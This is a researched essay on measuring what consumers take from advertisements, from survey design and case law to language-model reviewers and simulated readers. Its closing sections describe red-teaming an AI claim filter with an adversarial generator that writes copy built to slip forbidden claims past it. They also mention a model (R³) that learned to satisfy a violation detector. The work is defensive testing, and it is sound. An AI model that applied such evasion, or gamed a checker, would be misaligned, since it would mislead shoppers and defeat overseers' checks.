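The company first decides whose takeaways matter. For the magnesium powder, that might be adults who have bought a food supplement in the past six months. If the company plans to show the advertisement only to people who search for help with insomnia, it should survey those people instead. Researchers then randomly assign each person to see either the advertisement or a control version of it.

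Every respondent should see a complete advertisement, including the photograph and any small print. The FTC prefers questioning people right after they see the advertisement to waiting one to three days, because a delayed survey mostly measures how memorable the advertisement is. However, people look harder at an advertisement in a survey than in a feed. Given Johar's findings on involvement, a survey could overstate how many people complete an unfinished comparison and understate how many miss a disclaimer. Showing part of the sample the advertisement in a mock feed would help reveal these errors.

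The questions go from general to specific, so that the later ones can't influence the earlier answers. Andrews and Maronick (1995), in *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation*, call this a funnel. For the magnesium powder it might run:

1. What is the main message of this advertisement?
2. What else, if anything, does it say or suggest?
3. Does it say or suggest anything about what the powder will do for you? If so, what?
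4. Which of these does it say or suggest: the powder improves sleep, the powder strengthens nails, neither, or don't know?

"Strengthens nails" is a decoy, a plausible supplement claim that this advertisement doesn't make. If 5% of people choose it, roughly that many are probably guessing or agreeing with whatever they read. In a case about the salt content of Lean Cuisine frozen meals, the FTC accepted a decoy question about sugar. "Helps you relax" would be a poor decoy for the magnesium powder, because people who inferred better sleep might reasonably choose it. Researchers should vary the order of the options.

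Testers need to decide in advance which open-ended answers will count. Judge Scirica (1994), in *Johnson & Johnson-Merck Consumer Pharmaceuticals Company v. Rhone-Poulenc Rorer Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, describes two experts who interpreted the same survey about a Maalox antacid commercial. One found that 7.5% of viewers took "strongest" to mean better relief, while the other put the figure at well over half. The first had excluded answers such as "works best" and any answer given after repeated prompting.

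### Why the test needs a control

Some people will say an advertisement conveys that magnesium improves sleep because they already believe it or are guessing, so the measurement subtracts the result from a control group. Suppose 200 people see the advertisement with the sleeping woman, and 34% say it conveys that the powder improves sleep. Another 200 see the same advertisement with a picture of the tub in place of the woman, and 12% say the same. The net takeaway is the difference, 22 percentage points.

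Because these are samples, the true difference could be somewhat larger or smaller. With p₁ and p₂ as the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ as the numbers of people, the usual 95% interval is:

**(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]**

Here the margin is about 8 points, so the interval runs from 14 to 30. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take four times as many people.

The 22 points measure only the photograph's effect. The control still includes "30 evenings", which may have suggested sleep to some of the 12%. If a third version, with the tub and "30 days", produced only 6%, the two cues together would account for 28 points.

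A control can also differ too much from the original. If the company compared its advertisement with a few lines of plain text, it couldn't tell whether the sleeping woman had changed people's answers or whether any photograph would have. Andrews and Maronick describe two other kinds of control, a different advertisement for the same brand and no advertisement at all. Results from either can be hard to interpret after a long campaign. Kraft's cheese advertisements reached 95% of Americans an average of nine times in 1985, so people in a control group might have picked up the claim before the survey. Testing new copy before publication mostly avoids this problem.

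Judge Ambro (2002), in *Novartis Consumer Health, Inc. v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck Consumer Pharmaceuticals Co*, describes a survey that used this method in a dispute over a heartburn medicine called Mylanta Night Time Strength. The survey questioned 432 people in two groups. About 30% of those who saw Night Time Strength thought its relief lasted all night, against under 5% of those who saw the control, Mylanta Extra Strength, which left a net figure of 25%. Neither the interviewers nor the respondents knew who had commissioned the survey or why. The ASA's survey on weight-loss injections, by contrast, reported no control.

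Subtracting the control group's result can hide a problem when an advertisement exploits a belief that people already hold. Suppose that, among people with insomnia, 40% of the control group and 45% of those who see the advertisement say that the powder improves sleep. The net takeaway is only 5 points, yet almost half the viewers hold an unsupported belief. In a case about Ab Force, an electronic exercise belt, lawyers for the FTC (2004) argued that a survey shouldn't have to control for beliefs that the seller clearly intended to exploit. Although this was one side's argument, it is a good reason to record both the total and the net share.

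### How many readers are enough?

The FTC has won a case with a net figure of about 20 points. In *ECM Biofilms, Inc. v. F.T.C.* (2017), the Sixth Circuit upheld the FTC's finding that "biodegradable", in claims about a plastic additive, implied that the plastic would break down completely within five years. According to the trade publication Waste360, the share of people who believed this rose with the label from 13% to between 44% and 49% for a bottle, from 16% to 44% for a food container, and from 21% to 41% for a bag.

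Other decisions have involved smaller and larger shares. The opinions by Ambro and Scirica cover the private lawsuits in the table, and Andrews and Maronick report the figures for Aspercreme and Lean Cuisine.

| Advertisement | Decided by | Share who took the claim | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropicana juice (1982) | Appeal court | 7.5% | Yes |
| Maalox (1994) | Appeal court | 7.5% on the strictest count | No |
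| Mylanta Night Time Strength (2002) | Appeal court | 15% from the name alone | Yes, for a preliminary injunction |
| Aspercreme, thought to contain aspirin (1984) | FTC | 17%, against 1% for a rival product | FTC accepted the test as reliable |
| "Biodegradable" plastic (2017) | FTC, upheld on appeal | At least 20 points net | Yes |
| Lean Cuisine, thought to be low in sodium (1994) | FTC | 43% to 60%, with no control advertisement | Yes, with the FTC's own reading |

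The same 7.5% was enough in one case and not in another, partly because the legal standards don't set a percentage. The FTC looks for a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, while the Advertising Claim Substantiation Handbook's *Implied Claims and Communication Surveys* quotes a court that required "a not insubstantial number". Judges also assess each survey on its facts, so 15% in a reliable survey can count for more than 30% in a doubtful one. The percentages aren't directly comparable because some are net of a control group's results, some cover only answers to open-ended questions, and the Mylanta figure covers only people who mentioned the name.

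Judges also disagree about whom to count. When interviewers asked what Maalox was "strongest" at doing, about 90% of people said something about relief. Samuel Alito, then an appeal judge, thought this proved deception, because a court should consider only consumers who pay attention to the phrase and interpret it. Otherwise, he argued, an advertiser could escape liability because most people ignore advertisements. The majority instead considered what share of all viewers had understood the advertisement to make the claim without such prompting. Alito's argument is somewhat persuasive for copy optimised for sales, since people who pay attention are probably also more likely to buy. But his approach would treat a phrase that hardly anyone noticed as being as harmful as one that misled most viewers.

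In the FTC's "biodegradable" case, one commissioner wrote that the survey evidence was insufficient and that her colleagues had misapplied the "significant minority" standard. Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment With Consumer Survey Evidence* (2011) reports a ruling that judges need not consider a survey at all if the advertisement, read as a whole, could not mislead a reasonable consumer.

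### How opponents attack a survey

Leading questions are easy to challenge. The Maalox interviewers reminded people that the commercial had called the tablets "the strongest" and then asked what the tablets were strongest at doing. The trial judge gave weight only to the earlier, open questions. In the Mylanta survey, interviewers asked whether the label communicated anything about how long relief would last. The appeal court accepted this wording because people could just as easily have answered that the relief was short.

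A control may not correct a leading question. The lower court in the Mylanta case thought it would, but Ambro declined to adopt that view because the question might influence the test group more than the control group. "What does this advertisement say about sleep?" would have this fault, because people looking at a sleeping woman have an obvious answer and people looking at a tub don't.

Opponents also object to who was surveyed. In the Lean Cuisine case, the FTC surveyed women aged 25 to 54 who did most of their household's food shopping, had recently bought a frozen meal and weren't on a medically supervised diet. Lean Cuisine's maker, Stouffer, complained that this left out men, older women and dieters. The judge accepted the sample because it covered the advertisements' main target audience and nobody had shown that the missing groups would answer differently. He found Stouffer's own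 sample defective, partly because it contained too many men and older people.

Stouffer's control advertisement was also flawed. The company had removed the challenged claim but kept material about sensible, healthy eating, which could suggest low sodium. The judge called it "a control that assured the outcome", since two advertisements that imply the same thing will produce similar answers. The FTC had used no control advertisement, but the Commission accepted its survey. This was partly because other evidence indicated that consumers thought Lean Cuisine was high in sodium, so existing beliefs were unlikely to explain the result. Andrews and Maronick had both worked for the FTC, but in their account they also warn researchers to expect a challenge if they omit a control.

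*Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), the current guidance for American judges, says that whoever offers a survey should report the response rate and give evidence that people answered attentively and honestly. These points matter for online surveys. The FTC notes that a flawed survey can still be useful evidence, depending on how serious the flaws are.

### A publication rule

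A company can turn the results into a rule for deciding what to publish:

1. List every takeaway that a material share of readers hold, including any that the compliance team did not expect.
2. Set aside those that are only puffery.
3. Require substantiation for each of the rest, and change the copy if there is none.

A net figure of 10 points as the threshold for a material share would be stricter than most of the decisions in the table, though not the Tropicana one. A lower threshold would make sense for health claims. A takeaway should be cleared only if the upper end of its confidence interval is below the threshold. Otherwise, a company could get copy approved by surveying too few people to detect a problem. Suppose 9% of viewers and 5% of the control group take a claim from an advertisement. With 200 people in each group, the interval is about −1 to 9 points, so the takeaway can be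 cleared. With 100 in each, it is about −3 to 11, so the company needs a larger survey.

A high total share should also prompt a review even if the net share is low, in case the copy exploits an existing belief.

Under this rule, the magnesium company can't publish "30 servings, 30 evenings" with the sleeping woman, because it has no sleep trial. If it ran a sound trial and the powder worked, it could publish the ad despite the same 34%, but a word list that blocked "sleep" would block the claim with or without the evidence. The company could publish "412 left" if it sold about 200 tubs a day, because a reader who thought stock was running low would then be right.

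### Testing cues instead of every text

In 2002 the FTC put the cost of a typical copy test at $20,000 to $50,000, excluding survey design. Online panels have probably made testing cheaper since then, but even at $1,000 a test, testing 1,000 drafts would cost $1 million. Simulated respondents would cost much less, but they would be useful only if their answers matched those of real shoppers.

A company can instead test the cues that many drafts share, such as the phrase "up to". The ANA, an American advertisers' association, describes an FTC study of window advertisements that promised energy savings of "up to 47%". Many consumers were likely to think they would save the full 47%. The finding matters beyond windows because sellers use "up to" for many products, although the phrase may not mislead equally in every setting.

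For the magnesium powder, the company might test four cues, each in two versions: the photograph (a sleeping woman or the tub), the time word ("evenings" or "days"), the stock line ("412 left" or "412 in stock") and the question "Why settle for less?" (present or absent). Combining these versions gives 16 advertisements. If 100 people see each one, the company can compare 800 people who saw the sleeping woman with 800 who saw the tub, and use the same 1,600 people to assess the other three cues. With the shares in the earlier example, the margin of error for each cue is about 4 points. Four separate tests of 400 people would also need 1,600 people, but each margin would be about 8 points.

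This design can also reveal whether cues reinforce one another. With 400 people for each combination of photograph and time word, the share who infer better sleep might be:

| | "30 days" | "30 evenings" |
|---|---|---|
| Tub | 6% | 12% |
| Sleeping woman | 20% | 34% |

The word "evenings" adds 6 points on its own, and the photograph adds 14. If the two effects added up, the full advertisement would reach 26%, but it reaches 34%. The extra 8 points come from the combination, though the 95% interval is wide, at about 1 to 15 points. A company that approved each cue separately would miss this effect, so it should test any combination it plans to use often.

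Grouping drafts by cue also relies on wordings within a group having similar effects. "Nights" probably works much like "evenings", but "after dinner" might not suggest sleep. Testing several randomly chosen wordings from each group would show whether the group is too broad.

A generator optimised for sales can produce cues that nobody thought to test, so the company should keep part of its survey budget for a random sample of new drafts and for any line that sells unexpectedly well in a small live trial.

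## Can a language model stand in for the consumer?

Human copy tests cost too much to run on every draft, but a language model can read every draft. Companies can use one as a model reviewer or as a simulated reader. A model reviewer gets the advertisement and a policy, and judges whether the advertisement complies. A simulated reader gets only the advertisement and lists what a shopper would take from it, and a separate step then checks each takeaway against the product record. The British regulator already uses model reviewers to find suspect advertisements for people to examine. Simulated readers are much less proven, because researchers have mostly tested them on opinions and purchase intentions rather than takeaways.

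### Both uses on the magnesium copy

In this example, the reviewer gets the ad's text and photograph and the magnesium company's policy, which forbids its three unsupported claims whether the copy states or implies them. The simulated reader gets the same text and photograph without the policy, along with the open questions from a copy test. The outputs below are invented, but a current model could plausibly produce them.

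| Copy | Reviewer's verdict | Simulated reader's takeaways | Check against the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 servings, 30 evenings", beside a sleeping woman | Breach: implies better sleep | It helps you sleep | No sleep trial |
| "412 left" | Pass: states the stock | It is about to sell out | No sales rate to support this |
| "200 mg in every serving. Why settle for less?" | Breach: implies superiority | Rivals contain less; 200 mg is the ideal dose | No comparison; no evidence on dose |

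The simulated reader found a claim about the ideal dose that nobody had thought to forbid. A reviewer checking for three forbidden claims would have no reason to report it. But the reader's list of claims is useful only if the next step treats a missing fact as a failure, because the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim like "about to sell out".

Both uses need the finished advertisement, including the picture. A written description such as "a woman asleep" would keep the main cue here but might leave out a tub on her bedside table. The company can also show the simulated reader the control version with the tub, but the difference between its answers to the two versions estimates the photograph's effect on the model, which may differ from its effect on people.

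### What model reviewers can catch

In *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*, Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026) tested an automated reviewer for the American bank Capital One. A search step picks the 50 of 460 requirements most likely to apply to a draft. A small Llama model then compares the draft with each one, writes out its reasoning and answers true or false. The test data were synthetic. A language model rewrote marketing drafts to break a requirement, then rewrote them again to remove the breach.

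The best version gave the right answer 66.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and caught 74% of the breaches. The search step found 89% of the relevant requirements, so the whole workflow would catch about two-thirds of breaches if the two steps' errors were independent. Oddly, training worked best when the reward counted only the format and how closely the model's reasoning matched a reference explanation, not whether the verdict was correct. The low scores may be due more to the small model than to the method. The paper's example requirement is an explicit rule about disclosing account fees, and the results don't separate implied claims from other breaches.

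Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, asked language models whether 1,143 Instagram posts were advertisements under the Dutch advertising code, using only the posts' text. The set contained 592 labelled advertisements whose labels had been removed, 127 hidden advertisements and 424 ordinary posts. The best model had an F1 score of 0.93, while a simple statistical model using only words and word pairs scored 0.88. On 95 posts that had divided the human experts or left them unsure, the language models' scores fell by more than 10 points. The study tests whether a model can infer a post's unstated commercial purpose, which is a kind of implication, but not whether it can infer a claim about the product.

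There is reason to be cautious about relying on a reviewer's explanations. When the researchers added the text of the code to the prompt, two legally trained assistants rated the explanations as more helpful, up from 3.3 to more than 4 out of 5, but the verdicts did not consistently become more accurate. A senior legal scholar who examined four explanations compared them to the work of "a rather poorly performing first-year law student".

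AI models are good at recognising simple features in image advertisements. *Evaluating AI Models for Food and Alcohol Advertisement Classification Against Human Benchmarks* (Gitu, Cerina and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 600 crowd workers and three dieticians on 1,000 Belgian Facebook advertisements. Two of the models agreed with the dieticians' consensus more than 90% of the time on questions such as whether an advertisement showed alcohol. Agreement was lower on marketing strategies, though still within the range of disagreement among the crowd workers. Recognising what an image shows is very different from recognising what it implies, and neither these results nor Yang and colleagues' scores for video advertisements isolate implied claims.

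### The ASA's monitoring system

The best evidence on implied claims comes from a trial described in the ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025), in which a language model checked the text and images of nearly 6,000 alcohol-related online advertisements. The prompt contained the alcohol section of CAP's code, examples from past rulings and the principles that ASA staff apply. The model flagged the phrase "Gentle on the Waistline" because it implied a benefit for weight control, which sellers may not claim for alcoholic drinks. It also flagged "The night of your life", which appeared beside flying underwear and a cartoon animal, partly for implying that alcohol leads to sexual success. ASA experts agreed that the first was a likely breach and that the second needed investigation.

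The ASA's examples show that a model can recognise some implied claims, including ones that depend on a picture. But the ASA chose those examples and did not publish separate scores for implied claims. It says the model did very well on definite rules, but rules that call for subjective judgement remained difficult.

Overall, about 40% of the flagged advertisements had a possible problem, and the model caught about 65% of the problem advertisements. The 65% figure is an estimate based on a sample of advertisements that the model did not flag. Perhaps three in every 200 of those have a problem, so finding a few more or fewer in the sample could change the estimate a lot.

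Suppose a company used a reviewer this accurate as its only filter, and 40 of its 1,000 drafts had a problem. The reviewer would block 26 of the 40, along with 39 of the 960 harmless drafts, or about 4%. The 14 problem drafts that got through would make up 1.5% of the passing copy. If they sold as well as the misleading drafts in the earlier magnesium example, the stronger selection for sales would raise their share to about 45%.

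At the ASA, staff rather than software decide what to do about a suspect advertisement. According to an ASA briefing note, its Active Ad Monitoring system captures advertisements from social media, search and display, filters them with machine learning and language models, and gives staff a weekly list of likely problems with explanations. The system processed 59.6 million advertisements in 2025, up from 28 million in 2024, according to the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs*. These figures show how many advertisements the software scanned, not how many misleading ones it found or missed.

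The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* credits the system with 68 formal rulings, 23% of those the ASA published. It overstates the system's role by also crediting it with the amendment or removal of 22,383 advertisements, which ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* attributes to the ASA's work as a whole, including its handling of complaints from the public.

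The ASA's more recent *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026) shows a sensible way to divide the work between software and people. Software found 4,841 advertisements with human faces among about 13,000 and flagged people who might be under 30. Experts then judged whether they were, or looked, under 25. The five-year margin allowed for errors by the software. A company could similarly have its automated reviewer flag anything that might suggest sleep, and leave the decision to a person.

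### Simulated survey respondents

Simulated respondents are language models that answer survey questions as if they were members of the public. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) compared them with 9,300 human responses to 57 surveys about personal care products. Models that gave a numerical rating directly produced an unrealistic spread of ratings. The researchers instead had the model answer in words and converted each answer into a rating based on its similarity to reference statements. This method achieved 90% of the reliability that people show when they repeat a survey.

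The result is impressive, although some of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive and others for PyMC Labs, a consultancy. But purchase intent is much closer to a conversion reward than to a copy test. A simulated shopper may want to buy the magnesium powder because she believes the false claim about sleep.

*Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models predicted people's choices about energy better than chance, but not well enough for practical use. The models it tested are now old, and surveys about energy may be harder to simulate than surveys about products like shampoo.

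In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) comes closer to the legal question by repeating three published experiments on how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each decision came from a fresh session that included only one version of the scenario. If a session includes both versions, the model's answers can be influenced by its earlier answers or by clues to the result the researcher hopes to find. The same precaution would suit the magnesium test, with the sleeping woman shown in some sessions and the tub in others.

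Like the people in the original experiment, the models showed several patterns that contradict legal textbooks. For example, they judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair. They were better at identifying which factors matter to people than how much each one matters, exaggerating some effects and understating others. This is a serious weakness in a copy test, because the models might correctly find that the photograph suggests sleep, yet put the net takeaway at 5 points or 50 when the true figure is 22.

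Arbel suggests that judges could use simulated respondents to check their intuitions, much as they use a dictionary. Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026), who work for the Brattle Group, a consultancy that prepares surveys for court cases, are more cautious. In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, they recommend using simulated respondents to explore a survey's design, but not as evidence. A lawyer might use them to find a leading question before paying for a human survey. This use is more defensible at present. A search found no published test of simulated respondents in an actual false-advertising or trademark dispute. Researchers could rerun surveys from decided cases, but they would need to change the brands and wording, because the judgments may be in a model's training data.

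### Careful models and hurried shoppers

A model processes every word of an advertisement, including the small print, while a shopper may glance at it for a second. The model may also interpret the words too literally. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that working through a problem before answering makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" literally. If the same happens with advertisements, this extra thinking could make a model a worse substitute for a consumer.

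Older scores, such as BERT's, are a poor guide to current models, but recent scores still show a gap between models and people. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how accurately people and models recognised several kinds of implicature.

| Implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, such as "some" implying "not all" | 100% | 100% |
| Conversational, in synthetic examples | 91% | 81% |
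| Conversational, in naturally occurring examples | 78% | 60% |

On the naturally occurring examples, every model but one did worse than random guessing. "30 servings, 30 evenings" depends on its context, so it is more like these examples than like "some" and "all". A company's budget also matters, because cheaper models may do worse. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) tested five models and found that the larger ones came closer to human interpretations.

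Models can also err in the other direction. In the 2026 tests, models already leaned towards some of the implied beliefs before reading the remark that implied them. A model that associates magnesium with sleep might list better sleep as a takeaway from any magnesium advertisement. A simulated test therefore needs a control as much as a human test does.

Even a model that identified implicatures perfectly could wrongly predict what consumers think an ad claims. Harris's students often remembered "fights the flu" as "cures the flu", but the model might output only the weaker claim.

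To check whether the model reads ads more carefully than shoppers do, the company could add the footnote "not tested for sleep" and test the ad with and without it, on the model and on people who see it for a few seconds in a mock feed. Suppose the footnote cuts the share of people who infer better sleep from 34% to 31%, but cuts the share of model responses that do so from 34% to 5%. The model's responses would then depend on small print that shoppers skip, and the company shouldn't use it to approve disclaimers. The same test would show whether telling the model to skim makes any difference.

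### How many people would take the claim?

A model that always gives the most common interpretation will miss claims that only a significant minority of consumers infer, even though those claims can still break the law. If 20% of shoppers think "412 left" means the powder is about to run out and the rest read it as a stock count, 1,000 sessions with the model might all produce the stock-count interpretation.

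Running more sessions doesn't bring the model's answers closer to the public's. With 10,000 sessions for each version of the advertisement, the margin of error on the net takeaway would be about one percentage point, but that margin only describes how precisely the company has measured the model. The model's net takeaway could still differ from the public's by 15 points.

Giving each session a different age, income or shopping history may make the answers more varied, but not necessarily in the way real consumers' answers vary. Verasight, a survey company, says in its *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research* that simulated answers in its earlier work were wrong by more than 10 points on average for subgroups. Maier and colleagues got a much more realistic spread, with a similarity score above 0.85 out of 1. Even that score allows a gap of up to 15 points somewhere on the rating scale,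 which is wider than a 10-point threshold for a material takeaway.

The company should therefore compare the simulated and human shares for each takeaway on advertisements it did not use to set up the simulation, with separate comparisons for groups such as people with insomnia. Misses near the threshold matter more than the average error. Suppose human tests of 100 advertisements find 20 with a takeaway above 10 points, and the simulation catches 14 of them. Its detection rate is 70%, but with only 20 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. A company would need many more human tests before it could safely let the simulation approve copy by itself.

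### Mistakes shared with the generator

The generator and the simulated reader may be the same model or have learned from much the same text. If the generator writes "for your wind-down" because it rates the phrase as harmless, a reader from the same model family may rate it the same way and pass it. Iyengar's maths judges often accepted the same wrong answers, so a panel of several models wouldn't necessarily help.

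A company can check whether its simulated reader misses misleading lines more often when they come from the generator than from copywriters. It would run a human copy test on lines from both sources that the simulated reader has passed. Suppose people find an unsupported takeaway in 8% of the generator's lines and 2% of the copywriters'. The simulated reader and the generator may share a blind spot, or the generator may write subtler copy. Testing the same lines with a second simulated reader from another developer would help to separate these explanations. If it caught most of the generator's misleading lines and few of the copywriters', a shared blind spot would be more likely.

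The company should draw this sample from copy already selected for sales, because selection can make a rare mistake common. The sample also needs to be reasonably large. If people find nothing misleading in 100 randomly chosen lines, as much as about 3% of the copy could still be misleading.

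## How can an adversarial generator test a claim filter?

Reading random samples of live copy is a slow way to find a filter's rarer mistakes. If one in 200 passed advertisements is misleading, a reviewer has to read about 200 to find one. An adversarial generator is a model set to produce such advertisements deliberately, by writing copy that passes the filter while conveying a forbidden claim. The company uses the generator only to measure the filter and does not publish the copy.

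Engineers call this kind of test red-teaming. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on fact-checking software that go back to at least 2019. Automated attacks on language models are almost as old. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites a 2022 paper by Perez and others in which one model tests another.

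### From forbidden claims to verdicts

For the magnesium powder, the test might run as follows:

1. The company writes down its three forbidden claims and freezes the product record, the policy and the filter.
2. The generator receives the record and one forbidden claim, and writes copy meant to convey that claim without contradicting the record.
3. The filter passes or blocks each finished advertisement, including its picture and landing page, exactly as it would in live use.
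4. An independent judge reads a random sample of the passed copy and another of the blocked copy, and writes down what each advertisement conveys. The judge doesn't know the filter's verdict or which claim the generator was aiming for.
5. The company checks those takeaways against the record and calculates the filter's error rates.

Many of the generator's attempts will fail. Copy that passes the filter counts as an escape only if ordinary readers would take the forbidden claim from it. Liu and colleagues' survey makes a similar point about fact-checking, where an attack must stay fluent and keep its true label, or a wrong verdict may only mean that odd wording confused the software.

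In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite true and false claims using 23 persuasion techniques, to see whether a fact-checking system would change its verdict. Before the test, people checked whether the rewrites kept their original truth value by comparing 690 of them with the evidence, without seeing the original claims. For eight of the techniques, at least a fifth of the rewrites no longer had the same truth value as the original, so the researchers dropped those techniques. If they had kept them, they would have counted some correct verdicts as errors.

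### Choosing the judge

The judge should be a different model from the filter. If the filter judged its own passes, the escape rate would be zero by definition, and a second copy of the same model would probably miss the same lines. The judge should also be a model that the generator has never trained against. Tencent's R³ learned to satisfy a violation detector, and a generator can similarly learn to write copy that a particular judge classifies as misleading but shoppers don't.

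The labels used to test a filter can easily, and accidentally, lose their independence from the models being tested. *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests filters on real Chinese shopping listings, many of which disguise claims that advertising law forbids. Experts labelled 2,833 texts and 13,961 images without seeing any model's answer. But if an expert's label matched the answers of three leading models, it became final. If it didn't, the item was reviewed again and, if necessary, five experts voted on it. The labels that agreed with the models therefore got the least scrutiny, and the benchmark was later used to test those same models. A company can avoid this by rechecking a random share of all labels, whether or not they agree with the software.

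Human readers have to calibrate the judge, because the test concerns what people believe. The company can run copy tests on some of the advertisements that passed the filter, including ones the judge cleared, and use the results to estimate how often the judge misses a misleading line or flags an honest one. Expert opinion is a weaker substitute. Xu and colleagues' experts scored 0.69 for agreement on texts and 0.75 on images, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Those experts were also applying written rules rather than predicting what shoppers would think.

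### Three rates from 2,000 texts

Suppose the generator writes 2,000 texts. The filter passes 1,400 and blocks 600. The judge reads 300 of the passed texts and 200 of the blocked ones.

| | Texts | Sampled | Misleading in the sample | Estimated misleading | Estimated honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1,400 | 300 | 45 (15%) | 210 | 1,190 |
| Blocked | 600 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 360 | 240 |

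- **Escape rate** is the share of passed copy that the judge finds misleading. Here it is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 19%.
- **Recall** is the share of all misleading copy that the filter blocks: 360 ÷ (360 + 210), or about 63%.
- **False-block rate** is the share of honest copy that the filter blocks: 240 ÷ (240 + 1,190), or about 17%.

The estimates of recall and the false-block rate are also uncertain, with intervals of roughly 56% to 70% and 14% to 19% respectively. Without the sample of blocked texts, the company could calculate only the escape rate.

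The escape rate differs from the share of misleading texts that escape, which is 37% here, because it also depends heavily on how much of the copy was misleading to begin with. In this batch, 570 of the 2,000 texts were misleading because the generator was designed to produce misleading copy. If only 5% of the company's ordinary drafts were misleading, the same recall and false-block rate would produce an escape rate of about 2.3%. A rise in the escape rate from one year to the next could therefore come from a better generator rather than a worse filter.

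The false-block rate needs a separate test because the honest texts in this batch are mostly failed attempts to mislead and may look more suspicious than ordinary copy. The company should also run the filter on honest lines from its copywriters, including bold claims that it can substantiate. Leite and colleagues' results suggest that false blocks deserve as much attention as misleading claims that get through. When their main fact-checker had the right evidence, only 4% to 7% of the false claims it had previously caught got past it after a persuasive rewrite, but it rejected 39% to 45% of the true claims it had previously accepted.

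These calculations take the judge's verdicts at face value. If human copy tests have established how often the judge is right, the company can correct for its errors:

**true share = (judge's share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

Suppose the judge detects 80% of the misleading texts among those the filter passed, and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The corrected escape rate is (15 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or about 13%. If the judge detects only half of the misleading texts, the same 45 finds give an escape rate of about 22%. The second case is quite possible, because these misleading texts have already got past one piece of software. The company therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy on passed copy, since its accuracy on easy examples is a poor guide.

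### Covering claims, pictures and repeated attempts

An average can conceal a serious weakness. Suppose the 300 sampled passes include 50 for each forbidden claim in text alone and 50 for each claim in text with a picture, and that these six groups make up equal parts of the passed copy. The 45 escapes might divide like this:

| Misleading texts out of 50 | Text only | Text with a picture |
|---|---|---|
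| Improves sleep | 6 | 17 |
| Running out | 9 | 4 |
| Better than rivals | 5 | 4 |

The overall rate is still 15%, but it is 34% (17 of 50) for sleep claims with a picture. Small differences mean little with only 50 texts in each group, but this rate is far enough from the rest to justify a closer look at how the filter handles photographs.

The best way to group the claims that pass the filter depends on what the company sells. Yang and colleagues classify risky video advertisements by general scenario, specific violation and severity, and they describe mismatches such as subtitles that differ from the audio. Severity is worth recording because 20 claims that exaggerate a powder's flavour would do less harm than one that implies the powder treats a disease.

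Overlapping categories can make a filter look worse than it is. Xu and colleagues first tested models on each of six product categories separately, and the best model for text gave at least one correct label only 55% of the time, against 69% for the experts. They then merged overlapping rules and put everything into one long prompt. Most models improved, and a small Qwen model rose from 38% to 53%. Merging labels also reduces the number of possible errors, so part of the gain may come from the scoring. The items were harder than ordinary listings because the researchers had removed those on which every model agreed. Newer models might also do better.

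When a filter misses a claim, the tester should record why. In 79 of the 100 GPT-4o errors that Xu and colleagues examined, the model identified the relevant content but failed to connect it to the right rule. A clearer policy might fix such errors, but a failure to read the text in a picture needs a different fix.

The number of attempts matters as much as their variety. Leite and colleagues compared an attacker who picks a persuasion technique at random with one who sees the fact-checker's scores and picks the best of the 15 valid techniques for each claim.

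| False claims that got past the fact-checker | Short claims | Longer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Random technique | 7.0% | 3.9% |
| Best of 15 techniques | 75.9% | 43.4% |

Repeated attempts could produce most of this jump without a clever attacker. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one in 15 would succeed 66% of the time. At 3.9%, the figure would be 45%, slightly more than the researchers observed. An escape rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many attempts the generator made for each product and claim. A company that writes a thousand drafts and publishes the best-performing ones makes far more than 15 attempts. Published results are also hard to compare because, as Liu and colleagues' survey found, research on attacks like these has no standard set of models or metrics, and no agreed limit on how much an attacker may alter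 a claim.

Near-identical attempts add little to the test. In Leite and colleagues' test, success rates on short claims ranged from 1% to 38% depending on the technique, so a generator that had settled on one of the weaker techniques could have produced thousands of rewrites and made the fact-checker look robust. The company should group the texts that get past the filter into families of similar wording, and count both the families and the texts.

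### When to stop

Stopping at the first clean result makes the filter look better than it is. If 1% of the passed copy is misleading, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of it. A company that repeated the test until it got a clean sample would have a 75% chance of getting one within three tries, without improving the filter.

It is safer to search for new kinds of escape first and measure error rates afterwards. During the search, the company can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how likely the next escape is to belong to a new family. That chance is roughly the number of families seen exactly once, divided by the number of escapes. If nine of the 45 escapes are the only members of their families, the chance is about one in five, so the search should continue. The company might stop once it drops below one in 20. It would then measure the error rates once, on a fresh batch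 whose size it had fixed in advance.

The estimate covers only the kinds of wording this generator tends to produce. A different generator may have habits of its own.

### Retraining on the escapes

The company can train the filter on the misleading advertisements that got past it, but it should also include honest ones that look similar. Otherwise, the filter may learn a crude rule. If it sees "30 evenings" only in misleading copy, it could start blocking "We deliver on weekday evenings", as a word list would.

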